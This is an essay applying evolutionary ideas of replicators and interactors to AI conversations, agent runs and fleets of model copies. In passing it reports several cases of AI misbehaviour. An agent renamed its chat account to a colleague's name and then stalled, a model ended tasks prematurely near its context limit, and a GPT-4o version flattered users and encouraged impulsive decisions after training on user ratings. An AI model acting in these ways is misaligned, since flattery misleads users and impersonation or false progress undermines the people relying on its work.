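Some services send easy messages to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. The second model can't normally use the first one's keys and values, so it computes its own from the text. Beckmann and Butlin, who put great weight on those internal connections, take this as a reason to count two virtual instances rather than one thread. Keeling and Street think the character survives as long as the new model can carry it on.

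Congdon takes the case further by imagining two models that alternate at every token. He expects that they would still produce a coherent answer, though he hasn't tried it, and he concludes that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of single tokens. But his example suggests that a whole conversation can be cohesive, because if two alternating models could teach the student to do her titration, the shared context would be holding the lesson together without shared weights.

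Birch also mentions mixture-of-experts models, in which different parts of the network process different tokens. The experts all belong to one set of weights, so switching between them isn't a change of model in the same sense. Beckmann and Butlin point out that every token still goes through the same attention layers.

A real switch between models makes it harder to connect the conversation with one replicator. If the fast model finds the student's mistake and the slow one explains the calculation, both contributed to her good mark. The conversation can still be one interactor, just as a deer is one interactor even though thousands of its genes share in its success. But the conversation is poor evidence of which model is better.

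### Leakage between users

Because one pass through the weights serves a batch of unrelated requests, one user's chat could in principle affect another's. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 0.4 to 100 and then added another 0.4, because it would round away each 0.4 in turn. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. The order of addition in a model's arithmetic depends partly on the size of the batch, so a busy server can give the possible next tokens slightly different scores from a quiet one. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, this can change which token scores highest when the top two are nearly tied.

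*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, examined why replies vary even at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the highest-scoring token and so should produce the same reply every time. A passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025) gives the main cause as the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size, rather than processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation. According to a 2026 summary of the same title by Morph, a company that sells a code-editing model, 1,000 runs of an identical request produced 80 different outputs. With rewritten routines whose results don't depend on the batch, every run matched.

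Eighty versions can result from very little leakage between conversations. Once a single token differs, it enters the context and can affect everything after it, so a tiny rounding difference can grow into a different reply. This is a sign of how strongly each reply depends on its own earlier words. Other users' requests affect the reply only through the size and shape of the batch, not through their content.

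Some of the variation has nothing to do with other users. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that reusing stored keys and values could change the output even when every request was sent alone. In tests on several models and chips, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the disturbance had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. At ordinary chat settings, the software chooses between such tokens at random anyway.

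Engineers can remove the effect of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and got identical tokens every time, though each output was at most eight tokens long. One reason not to remove the effect is that doing so can slow processing. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), using the batch-independent method for a single request that needed exact repeatability slowed the whole batch of 11 by 56 per cent.

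A batch is therefore part of a conversation's environment, not a larger whole with conversations as its parts. It may affect how a conversation turns out, as the weather may affect whether a deer escapes a hunter. A fault that put one user's messages into another user's context would be much more serious for both cohesion and privacy, because the replies to one person would then depend on what the other had said.

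### Whether a chat is only an episode

One objection is that a conversation, even if cohesive, is the wrong kind of thing to be an interactor. A wolf hunt also has a beginning and an end, and its stages depend on one another, but biologists treat the wolf or the pack as the interactor and the hunt as something it does. Perhaps a conversation is likewise just something a model does.

According to Congdon, Chalmers considers a similar choice using the television series *Severance*, in which some office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home. We could count one person for each body or one for each stream of memories, and Chalmers leans towards counting by memories. The episode objection implies the opposite choice, since it counts by model, and the model corresponds to the body.

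Being brief doesn't disqualify a chat, since the musk oxen's ring may last only ten minutes. The more important difference is that a hunt changes the wolf. The wolf goes home fed or hungry, perhaps with a broken leg, and this affects its next hunt. The titration lesson doesn't change the model's weights, however badly it goes, so the model starts on the next user's question in the same condition. The lesson does change its own context, which builds up, affects later replies and then comes to an end. In this respect a chat is more like a short-lived animal than a hunt.

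The objection is correct that a chat, unlike a deer, leaves no offspring, but that doesn't rule it out as an interactor. Hull's definition requires interactors only to affect what gets copied, not to reproduce themselves. Whether a single chat can do that depends on causation rather than cohesion. The objection is strongest for chatbots with memory. If a tutoring chatbot's notes carry over from week to week, a bad lesson has a lasting effect on the tutor, and each lesson starts to look like an episode in the life of a longer-lived interactor.

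## Whether a long-running agent is a cohesive whole

An agent run relies on saved notes even more than a course of tutoring chats does. By the fourth hour of moving the billing program to its new database, the model may have none of the first hour's work in its context. But the files it edited and the notes it saved during that hour still affect what it does, and it can't finish the job without them.

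### What holds a run together

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and tracks its progress. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's task by a goal, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. In the billing job, the goal is a program that works with the new database. The agent might be allowed to edit code but not to send payments, and its budget might be nine hours.

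The goal links the steps because most of them are useless alone. Renaming a column of customer numbers breaks the program unless another step updates the code that reads the column. The budget links even otherwise unrelated steps, because spending three of nine hours on a false lead leaves only six for everything else.

When the harness starts a new context, the earlier work isn't in it. The software news site InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner, Artem Bredikhin, as writing that "every new context window is amnesia". He recommends keeping progress in files, such as a list of planned features and a saved version of the code after each change, so that every session starts from a working program. These files do part of what keys and values do in a chat. But they hold only what the model wrote down, and a mistake in them can remain after the context that produced it ends. If the model records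 that it has copied last year's invoices when it hasn't, every later context starts from that error. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) includes repairable memory among the things that long-running agents need.

The harness also affects how a run behaves. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the company's engineers added context resets to the harness. A run's results therefore depend on both the weights and the harness, though only the weights are the replicator here.

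Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that shows how tightly an agent's steps can depend on one another. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent somebody else the question, addressed to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question, so the fault in the later turns came from the earlier ones. Restoring the agent's earlier context wouldn't have fixed everything, because the account would still have had the wrong name.

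Lasting effects like this one mean that the right action depends on what the run has already done. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, paying again is a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite a test called UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 per cent of trials.

The billing database belongs to the run's environment, since it existed before the run and will outlast it. The notes belong to the run, because the model writes them for its own later use. Half-edited code is harder to assign to either, because it is both what the agent is working on and a record of its progress. This vagueness matters little, because an interactor doesn't need a precise boundary.

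### Why the result is more than a sum

Suppose the billing job needs 20 steps, and each has a 95 per cent chance of success whatever happens in the others. If a single failure ruins the job, the chance that the run succeeds is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gets each step right with probability p, its success rate over the run falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The success rate drops below half at the 14th step if the model is 95 per cent accurate per step, and at the 69th if it is 99 per cent accurate.

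On average, the agent still gets 19 of the 20 steps right, so adding up marks for separate steps would give it 95 per cent. But the company can't send bills from a partly moved program, so the run is functionally nonadditive.

This is weak evidence of cohesion, though. Twenty strangers in different cities could each answer one quiz question and win a prize only if all of them are right. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, they too have a 36 per cent chance of winning, but only the prize rule connects them. Taking logarithms would also turn the product of the probabilities back into a sum. It would be better evidence if the steps changed one another's chances of success.

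Recovery from errors does this. If later steps find and repair half of the mistakes, and the repairs themselves don't fail, the run's chance of success becomes

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5)²⁰ = 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60

A test at step 12 may expose a mistake from step 5, so the harm from step 5 depends on step 12. Measuring step 5 alone would not reveal this dependence.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect over longer runs with invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25 per cent chance at each step of repairing it, about six in ten survive.

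Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Because the researchers changed the history themselves, this is good evidence that earlier steps cause changes in later ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the effect, but their later steps still depended on earlier ones because updating a running total requires the previous total.

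Errors often stay in a run even when the agent could have corrected them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents that operate computers took over partway through their own failed runs, without being warned that anything was wrong. They passed 15.6 per cent of the time when they recognised the error they had inherited and 12.2 per cent when they didn't, so noticing a mistake rarely led to a recovery. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, most of them short, and found that the original fault typically entered 18 per cent of the way through and the visible symptom typically appeared after another 67 per cent of the run. An AI model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures can't show how often errors spread in runs that succeed. But the results fit the view that a run's early steps still affect it much later.

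Interventions like Sinha and colleagues' are more informative about this dependence than success rates alone. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a roughly constant rate as tasks get longer, as they would if the risk at each step were the same whatever came before. In 2026 he concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that success curves can't show this, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half the runs are on easy tasks, with a 1 per cent chance of failing each minute, and half are on hard tasks, with a 10 per cent chance. After half an hour, most of the surviving runs are easy ones, so the average risk has fallen from 5.5 per cent a minute to about 1.5, although it hasn't changed in any run.

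Repeated runs give some evidence of compositional stability. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts were independent. Runs with the same model, tools and task tend to end the same way, but very easy and very hard tasks would produce this agreement whether or not the runs were cohesive.

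A more direct check is to cut runs at each new context and see whether the pieces behave consistently. The fifth contexts of two billing runs might contain the same kinds of step but end differently, because one inherited accurate notes and the other a false record of which invoices the run had copied. Whole runs should give more consistent results, because they include the steps that produced the notes. If they do, a single context would be the wrong scale in Bourrat's terms.

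### A call, a workflow or a whole project

The right scale is harder to identify in real projects. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, used Claude models to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes about 50 workflows over 11 days, with one engineer in charge and about 64 agents working at once at the peak. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in making the project look impressive, but he explains in detail how its parts were connected.

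A single call to a model, which might produce one command or stretch of code, is too small a unit. Sumner's workflows combined calls into a repeated loop. One agent wrote code, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers had their own contexts and saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library but released it before the library needed it. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the fault before it went further. This loop is a good candidate for a cohesive whole when the question is whether a file has been translated correctly. Sumner ran it on more than a thousand files, so there are many similar loops to compare.

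The workflow is a less convincing unit. Sumner writes that after the agents had translated all the files, "absolutely none of it worked yet". Another workflow had to clear about 16,000 compiler errors, and others had to get the tests to pass. He divided the translation into four groups of 16 agents because one group was too slow and a separate copy of the code for each agent would have filled the disk. Moving a few files from one group to another would probably have changed very little, as with a botanist's divisions along the riverbank.

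The agents also affected one another in ways that didn't make them a whole. Early on, one agent set aside the unsaved changes in their shared folder, another brought them back, and then another command discarded them. Sumner solved this by forbidding such commands, which reduced the contact between agents and let the work continue. A shared guide to translating the code connected the agents' work productively, as did the need for every file to fit the others.

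The project is the best candidate for the interactor in the outcome that mattered most, a working Bun in Rust. The translated files did nothing separately, but together they passed the full set of tests on all six platforms. But there was only one such port, so nobody can check whether projects with the same parts reliably turn out alike.

Sumner's own role complicates this further, because he read the agents' output throughout and changed the workflows when they went wrong. If he belongs to the environment, as the user of a chatbot does, then part of what held the project together came from outside it. Hull's definition doesn't require a whole to hold itself together, so his role doesn't disqualify the project, but it makes the port weaker evidence of what the agents would have done as a group without him.

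Agents started separately may not remain separate wholes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that separately started agents exchanged messages and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

### Runs that use several models

Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for "much of" the port, so other models may have done some of the rest. A run can mix models when a router chooses a model for each request, or when a fallback model takes over because the first is overloaded. The main agent may also give part of the job to a subagent, which works in its own context and may run on different weights.

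Suppose that in the billing job a large model makes the plan and a small, cheap one searches the code. Alone, the large model finishes 40 out of 100 such jobs, because it uses too much of its budget on searching, and the small model finishes 5. Together they finish 80, far more than the sum of their separate results. This run is a good candidate for a single cohesive whole, but it contains two replicators. A router that distributes unrelated help desk questions among models does not create such a whole, because each answer would be just as good if other models had handled the other questions.

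An animal also carries many replicators, but most of a deer's genes reach the next generation through the same eggs or sperm, so they usually gain or lose copies together. Two models in a run can gain or lose copies separately, which makes the run more like a holobiont, a host together with its microbes. The Hawaiian bobtail squid hatches without the glowing bacteria it needs and collects them from seawater. Their light helps hide the squid's outline from predators below. The squid and the bacteria reproduce separately, but predators encounter them together.

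The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes holobionts among possible interactors, alongside chromosomes and species. Booth's and Okasha's doubts about cohesion apply more strongly when partners change often. Aphids inherit some of their bacteria from their mothers, so the same partners stay together for generations, whereas each squid has to find its own bacteria. Similarly, a product that always pairs the same two models has more stable partners than a service that uses whichever models are free that day.

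The squid and its bacteria can still satisfy Hull's requirement, because they interact with their environment together. The billing run can too, because it makes one connected series of changes to the company's database, whichever model wrote each change. The fact that the models are copied separately matters more for causation, since a successful run may lead to more copies of one model but not of the other.

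### Whether a whole has to last

A run's length is a poor guide to its cohesion, even though long runs look more like organisms than short ones do. An agent might spend nine hours renaming 40,000 photographs by date. If it gets one name wrong, the other names are as useful as before, so the run's result is close to the sum of its separate steps. Another agent might take 40 seconds to read an error message, find the faulty line and fix it, with each step depending on the one before. Wang and colleagues similarly define a long-horizon task by whether its outcome depends on keeping information, managing dependencies or recovering from errors, rather than by a number of steps.

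The parts of a whole also don't have to act one after another. Musk oxen in a ring protect each other at the same time, and two subagents can too if each relies on the other to guard against a different fault.

Cohesion is easier to test in a long run. An experimenter could delete the notes from a nine-hour run after five hours and see how the last four went. If the result was much worse than with the notes, they had been connecting the two parts. If deleting them made no difference, and the files from the first part weren't needed either, the run was probably two separate jobs recorded in one log.

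A lasting name and memory can also make unrelated work look like one whole, as a shared chat window can. When an assistant handles a firm's email for a year under one name, its work has what Prieto calls identity. But the work has little unity if January's hotel booking doesn't affect June's tax reminder.

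## Whether all the served copies of a model form a cohesive whole

The conversations and runs in a fleet all depend on identical weights, but they seldom affect one another. If a provider turned away half of a model's users for a day, the other half would get much the same answers, perhaps a little sooner. Deleting half of the chemistry student's chat, or half of the billing agent's notes, would damage the rest far more. Agents that exchange messages, like those METR investigated, are an exception, but the whole they form is only as large as their group.

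The spread of the served copies across many data centres matters less. *The Problem of Biological Individuality* (Clarke 2010) surveys 13 criteria that biologists have used to pick out individuals, and only one of them is a clear boundary in space. A honeybee colony lacks such a boundary but meets several of the other criteria. Distance counts against a whole when it stops the parts from affecting one another. In 1992, biologists used genetic evidence to identify a fungus in Michigan, about 1,500 years old and covering 15 hectares, as the world's largest and oldest organism. Clive Brasier replied that the fungus was functionally fragmented and had no definite edge, so it was better described as the centre of an infection.

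A fleet's average quality doesn't make it a whole either. If a model satisfies 80 per cent of its users, that figure is just a sum over separate conversations, as with the herd of fast deer. The average also doesn't show where the fleet's boundary lies. Any million conversations chosen at random would give the same figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and the conversations of everyone whose phone number ends in 7 very probably would too. Bourrat's compositional stability is useless as a test here because nearly every large group of conversations passes it.

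A better case for the fleet has to rest on traits that a single conversation doesn't have.

### Speed, price and outages

Users do affect one another through the machines they share. Suppose a served copy can finish ten requests a second on average and λ requests arrive each second at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time in seconds from a request's arrival to its completion is

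T = 1/(10 − λ)

A request takes 0.1 seconds on an otherwise idle machine. The average rises to 0.2 seconds when five requests arrive each second, to one second at nine, and to ten seconds at 9.9. Real servers handle requests in batches, so the formula behind these figures doesn't hold exactly for them, but crowding still slows them down. The total delay is much more than the sum of the delays the requests would have had alone, so speed under load is functionally nonadditive.

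The cost of serving a request also depends on how many other requests share the machine. If a machine costs $20 an hour to run, each request costs 2 cents when the machine handles 1,000 an hour and 0.2 cents when it handles 10,000. Each customer's traffic therefore lowers the cost of serving the others, at least until the machine is full.

The weights affect both traits somewhat. A larger model needs more arithmetic for every token, and a long-winded one keeps the machine busy for longer. But the provider chooses the chips, the batching software and the number of served copies. A queue connects only the requests that wait in it. If the European and American data centres have separate queues, heavy traffic in Paris doesn't slow responses in Chicago. If two models share a group of machines, a rush of requests for one can slow the other. The whole here is a pool of machines, which may be smaller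 than the fleet or include parts of several fleets.

Some outages are functionally nonadditive as well. Suppose ten served copies can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 95. If one fails, the other nine must handle about 106 each, which overloads them, and they may fail one after another. But if a faulty software update stops every copy at once, the damage is the sum of the interrupted conversations. Both kinds of outage come mainly from the provider's engineering, since another model of the same size and speed would fail in the same way on the same machines.

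### Rare failures and repeated errors

Suppose one conversation in ten million gives someone advice that leads to a death. A person who starts five conversations a day would wait about 5,500 years, on average, for one. A provider that handles 20 million conversations a day should expect two daily, so it can measure a risk that no single user would notice.

This rate depends largely on the weights, although the provider's filters also affect it. But it fails the test of functional nonadditivity, because the expected number of deaths is just the risk per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations. The chance of at least one death in a day is different:

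1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^20,000,000 ≈ 0.86

This isn't the sum of the separate risks, which would be 2. But "at least one" connects the conversations only as the prize rule connected the twenty quiz players, and the conversations themselves remain separate.

Errors that every copy repeats stem from the weights but are not functionally nonadditive, even though they look like a better sign of unity. Suppose 1,000 accountants each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a new tax rule. On average they produce ten wrong tax returns, and it is practically impossible for all 1,000 to be wrong. If 1,000 people instead ask the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its weights make it misread the rule every time, the average is still ten, but there is now one chance in a hundred that all 1,000 returns are wrong. A tax office has good reason to fear this more. Yet no conversation causes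 the mistake in another, and each would have gone wrong alone, just as identical twins can have the same inherited disease without either giving it to the other.

The consequences of separate conversations can combine, however. Suppose 1,000 investors ask a model about the same company within an hour, and it advises all of them to sell. One sale would hardly move the share price, but 1,000 could make it collapse, and the collapse could bring more worried investors to the model for the same advice. The effect is more than the sum of what each sale would do alone, and it comes from the weights, since a model that gave more varied answers on the same machines wouldn't have caused it. This is the most convincing kind of cohesion above the level of the conversation or run, but it unites only the conversations about that company and leaves out others, such as the student's titration lesson.

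### Reputation and withdrawal

Reputation connects a model's conversations much as it connects monarch butterflies. A blue jay that eats a monarch usually vomits and leaves monarchs alone afterwards, which protects butterflies that the eaten one never met. Similarly, one appalling reply reported in the newspapers may drive away thousands of people whose own chats had gone well, while a hundred equally bad replies that nobody reports may drive away only the hundred people who received them. The effect on customer numbers is functionally nonadditive, and it depends on the provider's publicity and response to complaints as well as on the weights.

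The birds recognise monarchs by their pattern, so other species with a similar pattern share the protection. People recognise a model by its name, so a provider can put new weights behind an old name and keep much of its reputation, good or bad. It can also sell the same weights under two names that acquire different reputations. The copies that share a reputation are therefore those served under one name, and they may not be a single fleet.

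When a provider withdraws a model, all its served copies stop together. This shared fate doesn't show that they interact as a cohesive whole. Passengers on a sinking ship share a fate even if they never met. Withdrawal is something the provider does to the copies, perhaps because of how the weights performed, so there is no trait of the whole to compare with the sum of its parts. Functional nonadditivity therefore doesn't support treating the fleet as a cohesive whole in this case.

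Some biologists treat shared fate as part of what makes an individual. Clarke describes a criterion that Steven Frank named codispersal, the extent to which two replicators pass to the next generation together. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. They now depend on the cell for their future, so they have little to gain by harming it. Similarly, a parasite that can only pass from a host to the host's offspring loses its own future if it kills the host. But Frank showed that this kind of inheritance isn't enough to prevent harm, because unrelated parasites in one host can compete and damage it.

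Served copies have no such conflicts, because the provider makes them all from one file and none can leave more descendants than another. But a lack of conflict doesn't make them act together.

### Janzen's scattered clones

The closest biological precedent for treating a fleet as one thing comes from the ecologist Daniel Janzen's 1977 paper "What are dandelions and aphids?" Many dandelions make seeds without sex, and aphids go through generations in which females produce young without mating. Janzen proposed that all the dandelions descended in this way from one fertilised egg are parts of a single "evolutionary individual", which he described as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2009, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). On this view, when one dandelion dies, the evolutionary individual loses a part, as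 a tree loses a twig.

Botanists call everything that grows from one fertilised egg a genet, and the separate plants it may consist of ramets. A grove of quaking aspen can look like thousands of trees but be one genet with a common root system. Godfrey-Smith gives a series of steps that makes Janzen's view seem natural. An oak's branches join above the ground and an aspen's trunks join below it, which seems too small a difference to make the oak one individual and the aspen many. Violets spread in a similar way by runners, but the runners break easily. If a broken runner doesn't create a new individual, perhaps an asexual seed doesn't either.

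A served copy is like a ramet, and the fleet is like a genet. *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a "super-organism"?* points out that Janzen's view assumes the members of a clone are strictly genetically identical. One of the main objections to his view is that they aren't. Loxdale (2003), in *Rapid changes in clonal lines*, suggests that every aphid in a clone might be genetically different if biologists examined enough of its genome. Mutations build up even within one body, and Godfrey-Smith estimates that two human cells, each 40 divisions from a common ancestor, differ by about 144 small mutations. Served copies of a model have no such differences, so they avoid this objection and satisfy Janzen's condition better than aphids do.

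Godfrey-Smith also objects that if a new individual had to be genetically new, a bacterium that divided without mutating would only be growing, and identical twins would be one person in two places. Yet bacteria plainly reproduce and evolve. So identical weights can't settle whether a provider that loads another copy has enlarged one individual or made a second.

The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann reject the aphid clone as an organism for a reason closer to Hull's requirement. For them, the parts of an organism must actually cooperate, with very little conflict. Ordinary aphids in a clone are so closely related that they could gain a great deal by cooperating, but Clarke reports that Queller and Strassmann don't count the clone as an organism because its members don't cooperate. Aoki discovered that some other aphids do, with soldiers that defend their clone-mates against predators.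 A colony with soldiers is a much better candidate for a cohesive whole than a clone scattered over a county, even if the members of both are equally alike. The soldiers can also protect unrelated aphids nearby, so the group that benefits need not be the clone.

The criterion in *Plant individuality* (Clarke, 2012) is more favourable to the fleet. Clarke argues that a biological individual has mechanisms that determine the level at which selection can act. In plants, mutations can make the branches or ramets of one genet differ, and because new plants can inherit these differences, selection can favour some parts of the genet over others. Served copies are exact, so they have no heritable differences to select. By Clarke's standard, a fleet therefore has a good claim to count as one individual in a competition between sets of weights. But a print run of identical books also has no such differences,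 and nobody would conclude that the books act together. Her criterion helps biologists decide what to count, but it doesn't establish whether the thing they count interacts with its environment as a whole.

A clone also spreads its risks more fully than a fleet does. Clarke notes that a genet dies only if all its ramets die. If a clone lives in ten places and has an independent 50% chance of dying out in each, it has about a one in a thousand chance of dying out everywhere. A fleet has similar protection against a fire in one data centre, but none against its provider's decision to withdraw it.

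### Fitness for the whole model

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) attaches fitness to how a whole trained model performs across its "task ecology", the mix of tasks it faces. Proposition 43 gives four conditions under which a population of models would be Darwinian. New models must inherit substantial structure from earlier ones, which may be weights, architecture, training recipe or data. Lines of models must vary in which states of the world they can tell apart. Developers must be more likely to copy, keep or build on lines with better expected performance in use. Finally, success must depend on how the whole trained model performs across its tasks.

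The last condition seems to favour the fleet, but Dalla Riva assumes it without testing it against the alternatives. "Whole" here means that the measure covers all of a model's tasks, not that the model's conversations work together. In the paper's mathematics, performance depends on the average error of the model's predictions over many pieces of text. If 70 per cent of a model's work has an average error of 2 and the rest has an average error of 4, its overall error is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6, whether or not the pieces of work affect one another. Dalla Riva also treats the trained model, with all its weights, as the organism, which combines the two roles that Hull separated.

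The paper's experiments put very small language models under selection. The models were trained on programs in Lisp, a language full of brackets. In one experiment, their training recipes differed in α, the share of the training code that kept its brackets. Dalla Riva scored each model by how much better it predicted real code than code with its brackets shuffled. The score was −0.002 when α was 0, 0.46 when it was 0.1 and 0.78 when it was 1. Recipes with higher scores were more likely to become parents of the next generation, and the average α rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations.

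In the other experiment, α controlled how much of the training included labels for whether the brackets balanced. As α went from 0 to 1, the models' error in predicting the label fell from 25.6 to 0.19, and selection raised the average α from 0.46 to 0.92. Dalla Riva points out that the labels gave the models direct practice at the test, a problem the experiment with missing brackets didn't have.

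The results are good evidence that selection on test scores can change a population of training recipes. But the inherited trait is the recipe, not the weights, and nothing in the setup lets one model's test answers affect another's. The results would look the same if fitness were only a sum over separate answers, so they can't show that a fleet is cohesive.

Dalla Riva is also cautious about applying the theory outside the laboratory, and calls its assumptions "more plausible in controlled microgpt populations than in commercial LLM markets" (microgpt is the small model's design). In a real market, a model's success may depend heavily on which rivals are available, the tasks may change quickly, and engineers may change their goals.

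### Products, open weights and firms

Customers usually buy a product that combines a model's weights with a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of every context) and tools such as a search engine. A travel assistant needs all three. The weights can't look up tonight's fares without a tool, and the tool can't discuss whether a traveller would mind changing trains. Together they can book a suitable journey, so the combination is functionally nonadditive. But this happens separately in every conversation, so it gives us a reason to count the prompt and tools as part of each conversation, but no reason to join different travellers' conversations into one whole.

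Grouping conversations by product has an advantage over grouping them by weights. Suppose the same weights power the travel assistant and a tutoring service that never gives direct answers. The tutoring chats will resemble one another much more than they resemble the travel chats, and a badly written prompt in one product won't harm the other. But requests from both products may wait in the same queue for the same machines. A grouping that works for explaining reputation can therefore be wrong for explaining speed, and neither grouping has to match the fleet.

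Much of a fleet's apparent unity comes from its provider. When thousands of unconnected people run a model with published weights on their own computers, the copies have no common queue or outage, and nobody can withdraw them all. Most of the connections between conversations are missing, even though the weights are the same as they would be in a provider's data centre. The copies still make the same errors, and the model still has a reputation.

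The provider can also connect conversations through its staff. If an engineer reads about the advice that led to a death and adds a warning to the system prompt, one conversation has changed millions of later ones, on every served copy. Because this connection runs through the engineer, any whole that includes it has to include at least part of the firm.

A firm is more cohesive than a fleet in several ways. Its programmers, sales staff and machines earn far more together than they would apart, and a loss on one product can use up the budget for another. But a firm may own several sets of weights and benefit from replacing one with another. Similarly, a dairy farm competes with other farms as a business, and its cows share a barn, a feed store and a farmer who may sell them all. But each cow gives her own milk, and the farmer can improve the business by breeding from some cows and selling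 the rest.

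## How results in use change the number of copies of the weights

A tutoring chat or a billing run can be cohesive without being an interactor, because Hull also requires causation, which here means that the outcome must affect which weights gain copies. A better mark in chemistry affects the number of copies only if someone, or some software, registers it and then loads, keeps, downloads or retrains one set of weights rather than another. A copying rule is whatever turns results into more or fewer copies, and several apply to AI models at once. One responds within minutes to traffic from every user, while another depends on a decision that a few managers make once a year.

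### Served copies and demand

The quickest rule is usually automatic. Software monitors how busy the provider's machines are and adds or removes served copies to match. Suppose one served copy can handle 200 requests a second. If 12,000 more students hear that a chatbot is good at chemistry and each send it one request a minute, traffic rises by 200 requests a second and the provider needs one more served copy. The software has no record of any student's marks and responds only to the extra requests, which good marks may have helped to bring in.

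The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published figures for its own service in early 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces part of the company's account, reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models together occupied an average of 226.75 nodes over 24 hours in late February, with a peak of 278. Each node has eight specialised chips, so the average was 1,814 chips and the peak was 2,224. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens for the same day. DeepSeek used all its nodes to serve users at the busiest times of day and moved some to research and training at night.

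These figures show the number of served copies following demand, but they aren't evidence of differential replication. The number fell each night because demand fell, not because the models got worse. DeepSeek gave only a combined total for V3 and R1, and if the two rose and fell in proportion, neither gained on the other. The total also counts nodes rather than served copies, and DeepSeek spreads each copy over several nodes.

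Even when one model gains copies relative to another, better results may not be the reason. A model that needs three attempts to explain a titration generates more requests than one that gets it right the first time, if the student keeps asking. A model that writes longer answers also keeps more machines busy. Price, advertising and habit affect traffic too. If users tried two models at the same price and then moved to the one that had helped them more, that would be better evidence that results affect the number of copies.

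Rival weights compete directly only when machines are scarce. A provider with idle machines can add copies of one model without removing copies of another, but when every machine is in use, an extra copy displaces a copy of another model or some training. DeepSeek's night-time rule may reduce the number of copies of a model being served while helping that model gain descendants, if the freed machines are training a successor from the same weights.

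### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A release can change the weights behind an entire product in a day. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT with one that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company chose it.

User ratings influenced the outcome in two ways. First, they helped shape the new weights: OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to the signals it used in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rated replies more likely. Later, ratings helped OpenAI choose between finished sets of weights. It ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their responses with those of other users, based on total ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns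 of use.

A small share of ChatGPT's users can still mean a lot of conversations. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 60 per cent of the replies they rate from the old version and 61 per cent from the new one. To tell this difference from chance, a company might want it to be at least twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With n ratings of each version, that requires

2 × √(0.60 × 0.40/n + 0.61 × 0.39/n) ≤ 0.01

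so n has to be about 19,000. The copying rule responds to an average over all these ratings, although each rating comes from one person judging one reply.

The test users seemed to like the new version, and it did well in OpenAI's automatic tests. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a version with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

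The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff monitored early use and feedback. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The new system prompt changed what the model wrote but not how many copies of the weights were running. The rollback replaced the updated weights in ChatGPT with the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's use at 500 million people a week, so this decision affected many served copies.

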